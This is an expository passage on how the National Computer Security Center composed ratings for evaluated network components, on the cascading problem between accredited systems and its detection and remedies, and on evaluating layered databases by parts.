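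According to the National Computer Security Center, a component's documentation must describe what the component expects of the others, and evaluators assume that the others meet those expectations. Components designed around the same architecture "should interoperate securely". That expectation is reasonable, but evaluators cannot test it by examining one component alone.

The Center therefore required that the connections in a finished network not violate any assumption made during the separate evaluations. Suppose evaluators give a file server a C2+ rating on the assumption that every line from it leads to a Secret device. If a customer connects it to an Unclassified computer, the server may disclose all its files while behaving exactly as it did in the evaluation. The rating doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the connection.

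Taking the lowest class also ignores the number of components. Fifty A1 components combine to A1 just as two do, although a flaw is more likely among fifty. The rule would be sound if a class guaranteed correctness, but a class only represents the strength of the evidence. The rule is therefore better seen as a convention for reporting that evidence than as a measure of confidence in the network.

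Officials apparently considered the matter unsettled. Abrams and colleagues left the question of how to compose trusted systems from evaluated components to future publications, although Appendix A had been available for three years. Around 1996, the Center's evaluation programme was still developing what it called a more integrated approach to evaluating components.

### Two A1 systems and two B2 systems

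The Center described a network in which two A1 systems and two B2 systems are all connected, and each has some local users. Under the lowest-class rule, this network cannot be rated above B2 as a single trusted system. The Center conceded that this rating could mislead, because it might not reflect the trust that the two A1 systems and the connections between them deserve.

Four systems form six pairs, and five of the pairs include a B2 system. B2 accurately describes the weaker system in each of those five pairs, but it is too low for the remaining pair, in which both systems are A1. Under the thresholds that Abrams and colleagues recommend, a B2 system may hold Top Secret data without categories if all its users have at least a Secret clearance. If some users are cleared only to Confidential, the system should be at least B3. An official who saw only the network's B2 rating would therefore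 have to keep Confidential users away from any part of the network that holds Top Secret data, even if that part were one of the A1 systems.

The Center said that a combined rating indicates a minimum level of security, and B2 is defensible as a minimum. But a minimum doesn't show where protection is stronger. It can also overstate the network's security because of cascading, in which an attacker who defeats several connected systems in turn can move information across more levels than officials approved any one of them to separate.

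For such a mixed network, the Center recommended keeping a separate approval for each system and controlling what the systems exchange. A single rating would hide important differences. The separate approvals do not combine into a network rating, however, and the Center acknowledged that they provide much less information than a meaningful rating would.

### The Verdix network

The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix Corporation, VSLAN 5.0* (1990) shows how the scheme worked for a commercial product. VSLAN, the Verdix Secure Local Area Network, links computers that operate at different security levels. Its formal evaluation began in October 1988, and the final report is dated 25 July 1990. The evaluators came from the National Security Agency, the MITRE Corporation and the Australian Department of Defence.

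The VSLAN consists of up to 128 circuit boards, each installed in a host, and a central workstation. A security officer uses the workstation to set permissions and review audit records. When one host sends another a datagram, a self-contained message, the sender's board checks that the officer has authorised it to transmit to that destination and that the datagram's label is within a permitted range. The receiving board makes the corresponding checks before accepting the datagram. If the sender may transmit Confidential and Secret datagrams and the receiver may accept Secret and Top Secret ones, only Secret datagrams can pass between them.

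The Center rated the VSLAN a B2 MDIA component, with B2 for mandatory control and C2 for each of the other functions. The combination rules give the same overall class. The evaluators studied the documentation and source code, questioned the developers and used the product. The report covers Verdix's formal security policy model, its analysis of covert channels and the results of testing, including penetration attempts.

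The VSLAN encrypts all its traffic with the Data Encryption Standard, the government-approved cipher, but the evaluators did not examine Verdix's implementation of it. They did not need to, because Verdix did not rely on encryption to enforce the security policy and the rating does not depend on it. A customer who uses the VSLAN for classified data at several levels must therefore protect the cable physically, and protect the boards and workstation to the level of the most sensitive data they handle.

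The letters MDIA suggest a complete system, and the Center held components with all four functions to the same requirements as ordinary computers of the same class. In the VSLAN, however, the subjects are hosts and the objects are datagrams. The VSLAN identifies the person responsible for each board, who starts it with a physical key and represents everyone using that host. It cannot tell which of those people sent a particular message, and it does not control what programs do with files inside the host.

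Abrams and colleagues explain why this is common in network equipment. Communications software is arranged in layers, from the physical signal up to the application, and how finely the trusted mechanisms can control access depends on the highest layer at which they operate. Mechanisms at the network layer, the third of seven, can distinguish one host or network from another. Only equipment that provides all seven layers can distinguish individual users. The VSLAN works at the lowest two layers.

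The Center therefore left a good deal of work to whoever built the complete network:

- Every host must interpret sensitivity labels correctly, either by using a common convention or by translating between its own labels and the VSLAN's.
- To control access across the network, the integrator needs a way to authenticate connections in the higher layers and a list of the people who may use each host.
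- Hosts must follow the VSLAN's addressing convention and supply correct destination addresses.
- On a trusted host, the communications software above the VSLAN may need assurance of its own, depending on how far others rely on that host.

Suppose an integrator attaches several single-level C2 hosts to the VSLAN. The calculation gives B2, because the VSLAN's mandatory control is B2 and the other functions are C2. The result is the same whether the hosts identify their users to one another properly or accept any message from an authorised machine. The second case should fail the rules for joining components, because the identity protocol would be inadequate for a policy about individuals. But the types and classes do not show the problem, because the letters I and D do not indicate whether a component recognises people or machines.

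The Center applied the same caution to two VSLANs joined through another network. The communication system between them must provide the necessary security services, even though the equipment at both ends is the same model and has the same rating.

### Few components to combine

By January 1992, four and a half years after the TNI appeared, the National Security Agency's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992) listed only two network components with completed evaluations, the VSLAN and the Secure Network Server from Boeing's Multi-Level Secure Local Area Network. The Boeing server, rated A1, had entered evaluation as an MI-component, so discretionary control and audit had to come from a special network management node and the attached devices.

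Boeing had also submitted a version with the management node. That version was still in design analysis, a stage before formal evaluation. Gemini Computers' Trusted Network Processor, another candidate for division A, and a division B candidate from Loral were at the same stage. Amdahl and Cray Research had network components at an even earlier stage. Novell, a leading supplier of network software, was not on the catalogue's list of vendors.

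The four letters also left out much of what buyers of some network products wanted to know. The Center later said that TNI evaluations of routers and firewalls had some value, but that the TNI did not recognise many of the mechanisms that a buyer might want evaluated.

Because only two components, Boeing's and Verdix's, were completed, engineers had little opportunity to try the combination rules on rated products from different makers. The lowest-class rule would give the mandatory control of the two products together a B2 rating. But Boeing's labels had 8 levels and 256 categories, according to the National Security Agency, while Verdix's had 16 levels and 64 categories. Before using the rule, engineers would have had to devise a labelling protocol and a range of levels that both products could support, and show that each product interpreted the other's labels correctly.

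## Connecting approved systems and the cascading problem

The rules for rating a network apply only when one authority can approve it as a unit, which is often impossible. Abrams and colleagues gave the example of American defence computers and NATO computers, which follow different policies and have no common authority. For such cases, the National Computer Security Center offered a second view, in which a network is a set of systems that different officials have already accredited and now want to connect. Each system treats its neighbours as devices that may receive only certain levels of information.

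A network of this kind may receive no rating, but the Defense Department required a written agreement between the officials responsible for the separate systems. Abrams and colleagues suggested that the agreement record the levels each system processes, the trusted behaviour expected of each, any dial-up connections, and the lowest clearance of anyone who will have access to the network.

The composition problem is narrower here than for a single trusted system. The officials take each system's approval as given and consider only the mandatory rules. They want to know whether the connections let information reach people who are not cleared for it.

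### Accreditation ranges and the interconnection rule

An *accreditation range* is the span of sensitivity levels that an official trusts a system to keep apart when it exchanges information with other systems. It can be narrower than the span of levels the system holds. For example, a C2 host with Confidential and Secret files has a range of Secret alone, and only a person who has reviewed a file may assign it a lower level for export. A B3 host with Confidential, Secret and Top Secret files might have all three levels in its range, in which case it would label each file with its actual level.

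The range of each connecting device must lie within its system's accreditation range. Under the *interconnection rule*, a system may send information at level s only to a device whose range contains s or a level that dominates s. If the receiving device's range contains s, the label stays the same. Otherwise the receiver raises the label to a higher level within its own range.

The rule permits some one-way traffic. In an example from Abrams and colleagues, one system works only at Top Secret and another handles Unclassified and Confidential information. The lower system may send a report to the higher one, which relabels it Top Secret. But the higher system cannot acknowledge the report, because the acknowledgement would be Top Secret.

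Administrators can apply the interconnection rule locally, since they need to know only the ranges of their immediate neighbours. The Center concluded that if everyone follows the rule, no system will receive information at a level it is not accredited to handle. That is true as long as the labels are correct, but an attacker who can change a label inside one system can send the mislabelled file onward without breaking the rule.

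### The risk index

Officials needed some way to decide how strong a system must be for the information and users it has. The Defense Department's 1985 guidance on environments, known as the Yellow Book, had them calculate a *risk index* by subtracting a rating for the least-cleared user from a rating for the most sensitive data. Without categories, the ratings are as follows:

| Level | Rating as the lowest clearance | Rating as the highest data |
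|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0 | 0 |
| Unclassified but sensitive | 1 | 1 |
| Confidential | 2 | 2 |
| Secret | 3 | 3 |
| Top Secret | 4 or 5, depending on the background investigation | 5 |

Top Secret data rates two points above Secret because its loss would do exceptionally grave, rather than serious, damage to national security. The guidance recommends at least class B1 for an index of 1, B2 for 2, B3 for 3 and A1 for 4. Top Secret data combined with uncleared users gives an index of 5, which was beyond the computer security technology of the time.

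These were recommendations, and officials under operational pressure sometimes approved systems that fell short of them. The users of such a system may have accepted the extra risk, but connecting it to a network also exposes the users of other systems. The Center called this the *propagation of local risk*. It advised officials to consider one-way connections, manual review of what the weak system sends, or encryption to isolate it. On the Defense Data Network, which had many kinds of subscriber, one approach was to put non-conforming systems into closed communities that could not communicate directly with the others.

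### Three levels across two systems

Cascading can occur even when every system has the recommended class. *The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991) reports that Stephen Walker and James Anderson separately raised the concern at a Defense Department workshop in 1985. Appendix C of the TNI contains the first published discussion.

In the Center's example, system A holds Secret and Top Secret information, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. System B holds Confidential and Secret information, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. The risk index is 5 − 3 = 2 for A and 3 − 2 = 1 for B, so suppose that A has a B2 rating and B has a B1 rating. A link between them carries Secret information in both directions. An attacker could then do the following:

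1. Defeat the protection in A and relabel a Top Secret file as Secret.
2. Send the file to B over the link.
3. Defeat the protection in B and relabel the file as Confidential.

A user of B with only a Confidential clearance can now read the Top Secret file. If one computer held that file and served that user, its risk index would be 5 − 2 = 3 and it would need a B3 rating. The attacker got the same result by defeating a B2 system and a B1 system. The interconnection rule doesn't prevent this, because the file crosses the link with a Secret label and both ranges include Secret.

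The Center said a cascading problem exists when an attacker can use network connections to compromise information across a range of levels greater than the accreditation range of any system he must defeat. This definition does not quite fit the Center's solution, which is to replace system A or system B with a B3 system. If A becomes a B3 system but keeps its range of Secret to Top Secret, the network still has a cascading problem under this definition.

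Millen corrected the definition by comparing the risk index of the whole span with the *penetration resistance* of the systems the attacker must defeat. He defined a system's penetration resistance as the highest risk index for which officials could soundly approve it, even if they have approved it for a narrower range. A B1 system therefore has a resistance of 1, and a B3 system has 3. The resistance of a path through several systems is the highest resistance of any system on it. In the example, the path's resistance is 2, which is less than the risk index of 3.

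### The nesting condition

The simplest test for cascading, the *nesting condition*, uses only the accreditation ranges. A network satisfies it if, for every pair of systems, the two ranges either share no level or one contains the other. The ranges of A and B share Secret, but neither contains the other, so the network fails the test.

A network that meets the nesting condition has no cascading problem if its sensitivity levels form a single ordered list. Millen and Schwartz (1988), in *The cascading problem for interconnected networks*, proved that nesting is sufficient to prevent cascading and sometimes necessary. Suppose there are three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To bring a Top Secret file down to Confidential, an attacker must defeat either one system whose range covers all three levels or two systems, one to lower the file to Secret and another to lower it from Secret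 to Confidential. If he uses two, both of their ranges contain Secret, so the nesting condition requires one range to contain the other. The larger range then runs from Top Secret to Confidential, so he has still defeated a system approved for the whole span.

A network that fails the nesting condition may still be safe. The clearest case is two systems with the ranges of A and B and no connection between them. A slightly more realistic case is a link that carries information only from B to A. Secret files from B can enter A, but no Top Secret file can reach B's users because nothing can pass from A to B. The network still fails the condition because the ranges have not changed.

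The comparison should cover every pair of systems, including those with no direct connection. Suppose a B3 system D, approved for Confidential to Top Secret, stands between A and B. D's range contains both A's and B's, so both pairs of neighbours pass. But an attacker can lower a file to Secret in A, send it through D as Secret, and lower it to Confidential in B. He doesn't need to defeat D, because D never lowers the label.

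Millen used this arrangement to show that officials cannot safely treat a cascade-free network as a single system. A and D together have no cascading problem. If officials record the pair as one system approved for Confidential to Top Secret, and then compare it with B, the larger network also appears safe, because the combined record doesn't show the cascade through A and B. Millen proved that treating the smaller network as one system is safe if every multilevel system in it has enough resistance for that network's whole range. This condition is close to the common level of trust that the Center required of a single trusted system, so officials may ignore the internal structure mostly in cases where they didn't need the second view.

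Categories cause a further difficulty because they make some levels incomparable. In another of Millen's examples, with category names added here for illustration, system X lowers a file from Top Secret nuclear to Secret nuclear. System Y raises it to Secret with both the nuclear and cryptographic categories, which is legal because the new level dominates the old one. System Z then lowers it to Confidential cryptographic. The ranges of X and Z have no level in common, and Y's range contains both, so the network satisfies the nesting condition. But the attacker needs to defeat only X and Z, each with a resistance of 2, to cross a span with a risk index of 4 on the scale Millen used.

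Leonard Monk of MITRE found a stricter condition that works with categories, given reasonable assumptions about the ranges and the risk index. If two ranges are not nested, either every level in one must strictly dominate every level in the other, or no level in one may be comparable with any level in the other. The ranges of X and Z fail this condition because the combined Secret level dominates Secret nuclear but is not comparable with Top Secret nuclear.

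### The Cascade Condition

The Center also gave a formal condition that takes the connections into account. It applies when all the systems have evaluation classes, and it uses three definitions:

- A *protection region* is a pair (h, s), where h is a system and s is a sensitivity level that h processes.
- A *step* is an ordered pair of regions (h₁, s₁), (h₂, s₂) such that either s₁ = s₂ and h₁ sends to h₂ at that level, or h₁ = h₂.
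- A *path* is a sequence of regions in which each consecutive pair is a step.

A step therefore moves information between systems without changing its level, or between levels inside one system. Movement between levels may be legitimate, or it may exploit a flaw or a covert channel.

Let L(h) be the lowest clearance among the users of h. Let C(s, h) be the lowest class that the guidance recommends for a system with data at level s and users cleared to L(h). The *Cascade Condition* concerns every path (h₁, s₁), …, (hₙ, sₙ) such that sₙ = L(hₙ) and C(s₁, hₙ) is at least B1. Each such path must contain at least one step (hᵢ, sᵢ), (hᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) for which:

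- hᵢ = hᵢ₊₁;
- sᵢ₊₁ does not dominate sᵢ;
- the class of hᵢ is at least C(s₁, hₙ).

Any path that could deliver data to an insufficiently cleared user must require the attacker to defeat at least one system strong enough for the entire span.

In the Center's example, the path to check is (A, Top Secret), (A, Secret), (B, Secret), (B, Confidential). The lowest clearance in B is Confidential, so C(Top Secret, B) is B3. The path has one downgrade in A, a B2 system, and one in B, a B1 system. Neither system reaches B3, so the network fails the check.

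If a B3 system replaces A, the downgrade in A satisfies the condition, although the network still fails the nesting condition. If the link runs only from B to A, there is no step from (A, Secret) to (B, Secret), so the dangerous path does not exist and the network passes.

The Center offered a procedure that uses tables to approximate the Cascade Condition, which includes no method for examining every path in a large network. Officials first list all the systems in one table and give the table the highest class among them. They check whether that class is high enough for the range between the most sensitive data and the lowest clearance or level in the table. Then, for each lower class, they group the systems at or below that class that can pass information to one another, and check each group in the same way.

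In the example, the first table contains A and B, and its class is B2. It spans Top Secret to Confidential, which requires B3, so the officials should not make the connection. If A were a B3 system, the first table would pass, and so would the table for class B2, which would contain only B.

The Center said it had derived the procedure "largely through trial and error" and that the procedure's results were reasonable and consistent with the guidance. By 1990, Abrams and colleagues regarded the procedure as a conservative approximation only when all communication runs in both directions. They said better methods had superseded both the tables and the Cascade Condition.

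### The cost of detection and repair

Millen's method represents the network as a graph with one point for each protection region. A step along a network link, or upward inside a system, has zero resistance. A step downward inside a system has that system's penetration resistance. The resistance of a path is the highest resistance of any step on it, in keeping with the assumption that defeating several systems is only as hard as defeating the strongest.

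Number the points from 1 to n, and let Pᵏ(i, j) be the lowest cost of travelling from i to j using only the first k points along the way. A computer can calculate these costs one point at a time:

Pᵏ(i, j) = min { Pᵏ⁻¹(i, j), max [ Pᵏ⁻¹(i, k), Pᵏ⁻¹(k, j) ] }

The best path is either the one already found or a new one that passes through point k. After including all n points, the analyst compares each cost with the risk index between the levels at the path's two ends. If the cost is lower, there is a cascading path. There is one from (A, Top Secret) to (B, Confidential), because the cost is 2 and the risk index is 3.

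The calculation takes a number of steps proportional to n³. *The Cascade Vulnerability Problem for Distributed Systems* (Gritzalis, Katsikas and Spinellis, 1997) compared it with other algorithms. For n systems with a levels each, Fitch and Hoffman's algorithm takes time proportional to a³n³. Horton's takes time proportional to only an³, but it does not handle categories. For 100 systems with four levels each, ignoring constant factors, Fitch and Hoffman's would take 64 million steps and Horton's 4 million. Both are manageable, so detecting a cascade takes little computation.

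Finding the cheapest repair is much harder. Horton argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method always solves it in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Analysts can still write it as an integer linear program, with a variable for each possible upgrade that is 1 if they choose it and 0 if they reject it. They minimise the total cost of the chosen upgrades, on condition that every cascading path contains at least one system whose upgrade corrects that path. Gritzalis and colleagues noted that efficient techniques give acceptable solutions to programs of this kind, though not always the best ones.

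### Connecting systems with different access lists

In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian found a similar contrast between detection and repair for systems that use access lists instead of sensitivity levels. They required a combined system to preserve any access allowed within one system and to block any access forbidden within one system, even if it takes an indirect route.

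They illustrated the danger with a corporate merger. At a research organisation, Alice may read Bob's files, but Bob may not read hers. At the company that buys it, Diana may read the files of Charles, a vice president. After the merger, the administrators let Charles read Alice's files and let Bob read Diana's. Bob could now obtain Alice's files through Charles and Diana, although nobody changed the rules at the research organisation.

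A computer can detect such violations by tracing every chain of accesses, in time at most proportional to the cube of the number of users and other entities. Removing all violations while keeping as many of the new connections as possible is an NP-complete problem. Administrators can quickly find a set of connections to which they cannot safely add any more, but another safe set might contain many more connections. Gong and Qian found that the problem is easy when each system's access rules form a single ranking and the new connections contain no cycle. They considered this the usual situation in multilevel military databases.

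They also showed that if the systems form a star or a tree, and every connected pair is secure, the whole network is secure. In a tree, a chain of accesses that leaves a system and comes back must return through the same neighbour, so checking that pair will find any violation. In a ring, the chain can return through a different neighbour, so the network may be insecure even if every connected pair is secure.

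Cascading can still occur in a tree despite this result. A, D and B form a tree, and they have a cascade although each pair of neighbours is safe. Gong and Qian assume that every system enforces its own rules perfectly, and they look for chains of permitted accesses, whereas cascading analysis assumes that an attacker can break the rules of some systems. A network can therefore satisfy Gong and Qian's definition and still have a cascading problem.

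### Remedies

The Center's first remedy is to use a stronger system. In its example, upgrading either A or B to B3 is sufficient. The stronger system must be somewhere the attacker has to lower a label, so inserting the B3 system D between A and B did not help. The remedy preserves all communication but requires replacing a working system with a more highly rated one.

Officials can instead remove a link. This is reliable and requires no assumption about how well any system resists attack, but it is practical only if nobody needs the link. A one-way link may be a useful compromise when information only has to move upward.

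End-to-end encryption can help when a system only relays messages. In another of the Center's examples, A sends messages to a system C through B. If A encrypts them for C, B handles only encrypted text, which A can safely release to it at the Confidential level. An attacker who has relabelled a Top Secret file in A can no longer use B to downgrade it to Confidential. Encryption doesn't help when A and B need to exchange Secret files, because B must read what A sends.

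Encryption devices can also make a cascade harder to find. Millen described A and B communicating through a pair of highly trusted encryption devices, each approved for every level in the network. An attacker can get a Top Secret file from A to B's Confidential users by defeating only A and B, because the devices, working correctly, carry the file from A to B at the Secret level. If the analyst draws only the physical connections, however, it appears that the attacker must defeat one of the devices. The analyst should therefore draw a direct link between any two systems that communicate through encryption.

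Abrams and colleagues added a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. Cascading depends on malicious programs in several systems acting together, so administrators can try to keep unexamined software off those systems, or at least prevent it from using the network. The protection is limited by how well administrators can control what people install.

### Whether two systems are harder to defeat than one

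All these calculations use an evaluation class as a measure of resistance to attack, but it is a rough measure at best, since two products in the same class may differ greatly in how easily an attacker can defeat them. The Yellow Book's risk index also leaves out the number of users and how many of them have each clearance, and Abrams and colleagues thought that these factors might matter more in a network. They mentioned a more detailed method that takes into account whether users can write their own programs. This ability seems relevant to cascading, since an attacker needs malicious software in more than one place.

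If A's B3 rating overstates its resistance, a connection that should fail the Cascade Condition may pass it. Taking the highest resistance on a path is a cautious assumption only if the individual resistances are accurate.

When they are right, this assumption may be too cautious. The attacker in the Center's example must find a flaw in A, find another in B, and get malicious programs in both to cooperate. T. M. P. Lee argued in 1989 that, if the sources of the flaws are independent, a cascade of two B2 systems resists attack about as well as one B3 system, or better. As Gritzalis and colleagues present the calculation, the probability of defeating both systems is roughly the square of the probability of defeating one, so an attacker with a 10 per cent chance against each has about a 1 per cent chance against both. Lee's result does not settle the Center's example, however, because the guidance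 requires only B1 for system B.

If A and B are both B2 systems and run the same operating system, a flaw that lets the attacker relabel files in A will probably let him do so in B. His chance of defeating both is then close to 10 per cent, so the second system adds almost no protection. Even if a flaw in A has only a 50 per cent chance of also working in B, and he has his usual 10 per cent chance there when it doesn't, he defeats both 5.5 per cent of the time, more than five times the figure for independent systems.

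Lee acknowledged that independence is difficult to demonstrate in practice. Two systems may share a flaw because they contain the same trusted computing base, or because different companies have implemented the same faulty design. Distance between the machines does not necessarily help either. Abrams and colleagues pointed out that attackers had already used viruses to get software onto computers without physical access to them.

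Some people argued that cascading was not worth worrying about because staff had always been able to carry tapes between unconnected computers. Millen replied that if staff did this routinely, it could be a reason to analyse those computers for cascading too.

The Center allowed officials to disregard a possible cascade if they could show that coordinated attacks on the two systems were unlikely, for instance because the systems shared no software or users. Officials had to compare the systems themselves to show this, rather than rely on their evaluation classes, because two products can both be rated B2 whether they have nothing in common or are copies of one another.

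## Layered systems and evaluation by parts

The TDI deals with layers, where the TNI had dealt with peers. Suppose a company sells a database for an operating system that another firm makes and evaluators have already rated B2. The company cannot supply the other firm's confidential design documents. According to the National Computer Security Center, it would like to argue as follows:

1. The operating system enforces its own policy. Evaluators have established this, and it remains true because nobody has altered the operating system and the database cannot break that policy.
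2. The database enforces a further policy of its own.
3. The policy that users encounter is therefore the combination of the two.

If the argument works, the company can cite the published evaluation of the operating system and submit new evidence mainly for the database.

The argument fails at the first step if the database company changes the operating system. The Center warned that many databases insert code into the core of the operating system when they are installed. The old rating then no longer describes the software on the machine, so the database company must also supply evidence about the altered operating system. How much evidence it needs depends on the change. In a system cleanly divided into modules, a change inside one module may have no effect elsewhere, but sometimes it is virtually impossible to trace the consequences of even a simple change.

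### Dependency

Evaluators can evaluate two parts separately only if they know what the evidence for each part assumes about the other. The Center wrote sM for the specification of a part M, including its policy, and vM for the engineering arguments that M meets sM. Part A *depends on* part B if vA assumes, wholly or partly, that B correctly implements sB. If A depends on B, directly or through a chain of other parts, then B is *more primitive* than A.

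A database usually keeps its tables in files that the operating system provides. Anyone who argues that the database protects those tables must assume that the operating system keeps the files distinct and controls access to them as specified. The database therefore depends on the operating system, but one can argue that the operating system meets its specification without considering databases.

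Dependency is different from information flow. In one of the Center's examples, a mail server stores its messages in tables kept by a database on another machine. Data travels in both directions, but the mail server depends on the database and not vice versa. The database's specification covers every sequence of bits it could receive, so nothing the mail server sends can make the database incorrect.

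Mutual dependence between components is dangerous because it can make the arguments for their correctness circular. Suppose one airline reservation system has the flights to and from the United States and another has the flights to and from Europe. Each must produce itineraries with sensible connections, using flight times from the other. The evidence for each system assumes that the other is correct, so together the two arguments assume what they are meant to prove. Each argument may be valid on its own, but if one system stores local times and the other stores Greenwich Mean Time, both will produce bad itineraries.

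The Center therefore required dependencies to form a partial order, which has no loops. Many networks could not meet this requirement. For example, two kernels that rely on each other to label messages correctly form a loop. The two computers that number their labels in opposite orders fail in the same way as the airlines.

### TCB subsets

The Center used the term *TCB subsets* for the parts that evaluators may assess separately. The idea came from *TCB Subsets for Incremental Evaluation*, a 1987 conference paper by W. R. Shockley and Roger Schell, and the Center described its definition as a slight generalisation of theirs. In a companion volume to the TDI, Doshi, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) traced much of the TDI to that paper.

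A TCB subset M is a set of hardware, firmware and software, any of which may be absent, that controls the access of a set of subjects S to a set of objects O according to a stated policy P. It must also meet the three requirements for a reference monitor.

An implementation of a reference monitor includes hardware, but the definition of a TCB subset relaxes this requirement by letting a subset obtain its resources from more primitive subsets. A database can therefore treat the operating system as a machine that provides files. Every subset must still enforce an access policy of its own, so a network component that only collects audit records would not qualify.

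The Center set six conditions for evaluation by parts:

1. The designers identify each candidate subset, with its subjects and objects. No object may belong to two subsets.
2. They allocate the system's policy among the subsets, so that evaluators can trace each rule to the place where the system enforces it.
3. Each subset contains all the subjects that are trusted with respect to its own policy.
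4. The designers describe the structure of the subsets, and the dependencies form a partial order.
5. Each subset occupies its own domains of execution, which only that subset and possibly more primitive ones can modify.
6. The more primitive subsets provide what the less primitive ones need in order to check every access, resist tampering and permit complete analysis.

Even when a subset meets these conditions, evaluators rate only the complete system. They still record the results for each subset so that others can reuse them.

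The Center divided the Orange Book's requirements into *local* and *global* ones. The whole system satisfies a local requirement if each relevant subset satisfies it on its own. Discretionary control, mandatory control and the clearing of storage before reuse are local. For a global requirement, evaluators must also examine the system as a whole. Audit is global because the operating system and the database may keep separate logs and record the same person under different names, and an administrator has to be able to match the entries.

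The Center was inconsistent about security testing and the search for covert channels. It listed both as global requirements, which it defined as those that separate analysis cannot settle. Yet under its detailed rules, separate analysis is enough for both when all six conditions hold. The detailed rules are probably the better guide, because the Center followed them in its own worked example.

### Why earlier results about the lower layer survive

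Tinto explained why evaluators need not return to the operating system once they have finished with it. His argument relies on three premises:

1. The evaluators analysed the operating system completely at its interface, on the assumption that programs above it might be hostile.
2. The database can obtain services and resources only through that interface, and the operating system's policy fully applies to it.
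3. The database cannot alter the operating system's code or data.

As Tinto pointed out, the evaluators were therefore already free to try anything the database can do to the operating system.

**The analysis was complete.** Tinto mentioned this assumption only in a parenthesis, but it is a strong one. The Department of Defense had accepted that no series of tests on a computer could be exhaustive, so the evidence for the operating system was never certain. Adding a database does not weaken that evidence, but the database might call the operating system in combinations that no tester tried and expose an existing flaw.

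The database cannot bypass the interface. Evaluators can check this by examining the database's privileges. If it has no more privileges than an ordinary program, the earlier penetration tests and covert channel search already apply to it.

**The database cannot tamper with the operating system.** The other two premises are of no use without this one. If a database can rewrite the code that checks file access, tests of the original code are irrelevant. This premise also needs special attention in a layered system because evaluators have traditionally relied on hardware to show that nobody can tamper with a subset, and an upper layer may contain no hardware. At every level, they judge from the software whether the subset checks every access and is simple enough to analyse.

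Tinto's example is a processor with four states of decreasing privilege, such as the Intel 80286. The operating system runs in the most privileged state and keeps everything else out of it. The database runs in the next most privileged state and confines applications to the other two. Applications therefore cannot modify the database, and the database cannot modify the operating system. If the processor had only two states, the database and its applications would have to share one, unless the operating system created separate domains for them in software.

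The protection works in only one direction, since an error in the operating system can still corrupt the database. The Center gave the example of an operating system that inserts stray data into one of the database's internal tables while reorganising storage. The database might then make a wrong decision even though its own program is correct.

Evaluators begin by listing the properties that the database needs from the operating system, such as the preservation of file contents. They must establish each property with the assurance that the whole system's target class requires. If they cannot, or if the list proves incomplete, they withdraw their provisional approval and negotiate a new one with the designers. The Center wanted one team to stay responsible for the whole evaluation until it ended, because a late discovery in one subset could reopen questions about another. It did not require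 the operating system's original evaluators to return, but someone on the new team had to know that system well enough to take responsibility for it.

### A database that the operating system confines

A database can work as an ordinary subject, as in the SeaView research project's design, which Doshi and colleagues describe. The database splits each table that contains several sensitivity levels into single-level tables and stores each one in a file with the corresponding label. The operating system enforces the mandatory rules.

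Suppose an air base has a table of flights, with some rows Confidential and others Secret. The database program puts the Confidential rows in one file and the Secret rows in another. When an officer with a Confidential clearance makes a query, a copy of the program runs at the Confidential level, and the operating system lets it open only the Confidential file. For an officer with a Secret clearance, a copy runs at the Secret level. It can read both files and combine the rows, but it cannot write to the Confidential file.

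If a dishonest programmer hides code in the database that tries to show every row to everyone, the Confidential copy still cannot open the Secret file, and the Secret copy still cannot write anything that the Confidential officer may read. The hidden code could use a covert channel between the two copies, but so could any other program on the machine, and the evaluators have already searched the operating system for such channels.

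The database also enforces discretionary rules about its own objects, for example that only the maintenance staff may read the repair records. If this control fails, someone may see a record they don't need for their job, but they will not see one above their clearance.

This arrangement can meet all six conditions, because the database is not exempt from the operating system's rules and the operating system contains all of its own trusted subjects. Evaluators examine the discretionary controls, test whether applications can defeat the database, and check the global requirements. They do not attack the operating system again or repeat the search for covert channels in it. If the database enforced its own mandatory policy, such as one to protect data integrity, they would have to search the database for covert channels but would still not have to re-examine the operating system.

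Evaluators can also reuse the results in new combinations. If a second company writes a database for the same operating system, or an electronic mail service to run beside the first database, evaluators need only analyse the new software and the global requirements. If the first company moves its database to another operating system, the analysis of the database remains useful, and most of the new work concerns the new host. In each case the software must be exactly what evaluators examined, and the six conditions must still hold.

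Some customers do not need a trusted database. The Center imagined a command post whose weather, logistics and intelligence staffs share one computer but work at different security levels. If they do not need to share data, they can run three copies of an ordinary commercial database, one at each level. The copies lie outside the TCB, so nobody has to evaluate them. If the other staffs need weather data, someone can periodically copy part of the weather database for them.

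The copied data will be slightly out of date, but the Center thought this was often acceptable given the large reduction in cost and risk. It advised buyers to consider a database with several levels only if they needed to share data immediately, and even then to prefer one level for each table over one for each row or entry.

### A database that handles several levels itself

A company may instead write its database as a single process that serves everyone. This process can keep the whole flights table in one file, which the operating system labels Secret because some rows are Secret. To answer the officer with a Confidential clearance, the process must read the Secret file and write a Confidential reply. The mandatory rules forbid this, so the operating system has to exempt the process from them.

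The database is now a trusted subject of the operating system, able to view and alter objects at more than one sensitivity level at the same time. If the database program selects the wrong row, a Secret flight appears on the Confidential officer's screen, and the operating system does not stop it. Hidden code in the program could send him the entire table. Both the operating system and the database have to work correctly to keep the levels apart.

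This design fails the third condition, because a subject trusted with respect to the operating system's policy lies outside the operating system. The earlier evaluation showed that the operating system kept the levels apart with its own trusted subjects, which evaluators had examined, but not that it would still do so if another company added one. The Center treated the addition as a special case of altering an evaluated TCB and concluded that evaluation by parts was impossible.

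Designers gain little by redrawing the boundary to include the trusted process in the lower subset. The subset would then contain all its trusted subjects, but it would no longer be the product that evaluators rated.

The Center required a global assessment of the two layers together, with security testing and a covert channel search of the entire TCB, even if results for the separate parts were available. The database company could submit the pair as one undivided system, or it could follow evaluation by parts as far as possible and argue that particular earlier results remained valid. The Center thought reusing results would often save significant work, and suggested that evaluators might not have to repeat the local analysis of the operating system, but it would not promise any saving without examining the particular design.

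### Sandhu's objection

*Evaluation by Parts of Trusted Database Management Systems* (Sandhu, 1991), published in the same month as the TDI, complained that the Center's abstract approach had led it to assume the worst. Sandhu reported that the verdict on trusted subjects had dismayed many vendors, evaluators and researchers. He argued that in practice designers give a trusted subject a specific task and exemption, which is very different from an arbitrary change to the operating system.

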